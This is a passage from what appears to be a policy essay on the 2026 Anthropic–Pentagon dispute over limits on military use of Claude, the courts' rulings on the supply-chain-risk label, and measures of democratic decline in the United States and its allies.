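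These proposals would be much more useful if they were in place before the weapons were, because a president who already controlled an obedient drone army could ignore a court order. An off switch is a better check if judges can operate it themselves, but then the armed forces would worry that an enemy might find a way to use it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the United States had to decide who sets such limits, and Congress had not yet done so. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the military under terms that banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Drawing on the court's opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February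 and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Amodei said that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Pentagon officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, and to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was essential and the second that it was dangerous.

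On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

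The Pentagon had acted under two laws, so the case went to two courts. In late August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, and the government said it would appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers.

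On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those nobody had shown to be hostile (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

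### Who should decide

The government has a serious case. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws and funds the armed forces, while Amodei is unelected. Suppliers do not normally decide how the military uses their products. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, emphasises that the Pentagon need not rely on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

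Amodei agrees with part of this. He lists AI companies among the actors to fear, and he wrote in June that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI. If the company's leaders could decide what the armed forces may do, a coalition of democracies would hand part of its defence policy to people voters cannot remove.

But "any lawful use" gives little protection where the law is out of date, as it is on purchased data. After rejecting Anthropic's terms, the government could have let the contract end and bought AI elsewhere. Instead it gave Anthropic a label that no government had publicly given an American company before. The label also affects what other contractors may use in their military work. This gives Anthropic's competitors a reason to keep their own objections to themselves.

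The dispute is encouraging in some respects. Anthropic refused in public, sued the government and won in one court, none of which a Chinese company could expect to do. Congress can still write limits that would bind every supplier. But Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI from the military, since OpenAI signed within two days. The entente strategy depends on cooperation between AI companies and governments. The first serious disagreement over how to keep that cooperation democratic ended with the Pentagon removing the company whose chief executive had proposed the strategy.

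### Are the likely members still democracies?

Several organisations measure how democratic countries are, mostly by asking experts.

- **Freedom House**, an American research organisation, gave the United States 94 points out of 100 for 2010 and 84 for 2024. The Human Rights Foundation has noted that it also recorded a decline in India.
- **Bright Line Watch**, which surveys American political scientists, found that their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025.
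- **V-Dem**, a research institute in Sweden, stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy in its March 2026 report, for the first time in more than 50 years. It still considers the country an electoral democracy. It had downgraded South Korea in the same way the year before, and it has called India an "electoral autocracy" for several years.

V-Dem distinguishes electoral democracies, which have reasonably free elections, from liberal democracies, which also have courts and a legislature that can restrain the government. Amodei's proposals depend on those institutions to oversee military AI, but a country could lose those safeguards and still hold elections.

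Experts can be too pessimistic, and some may dislike the government they are rating. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. Their data don't cover Trump's second term. Fukuyama told Jacobin that the United States is in a crisis caused partly by decades of suspicion of the state from both left and right.

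Countries do recover from leaders who undermine democracy. In 2023, Polish voters removed a government that had weakened the courts, and in April 2025, South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office. Both recoveries depended on the rulers being unable to replace the people who opposed them.

These measures weaken the premise that a coalition of today's democracies would keep its power in democratic hands, though they do not make China's government less dangerous. The problem is most serious for the United States, which has most of the computing power and the leading companies. Its allies have some protection as long as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea make equipment and components that American AI companies cannot replace. The allies would lose much of it if Washington moved the whole supply chain to the United States.
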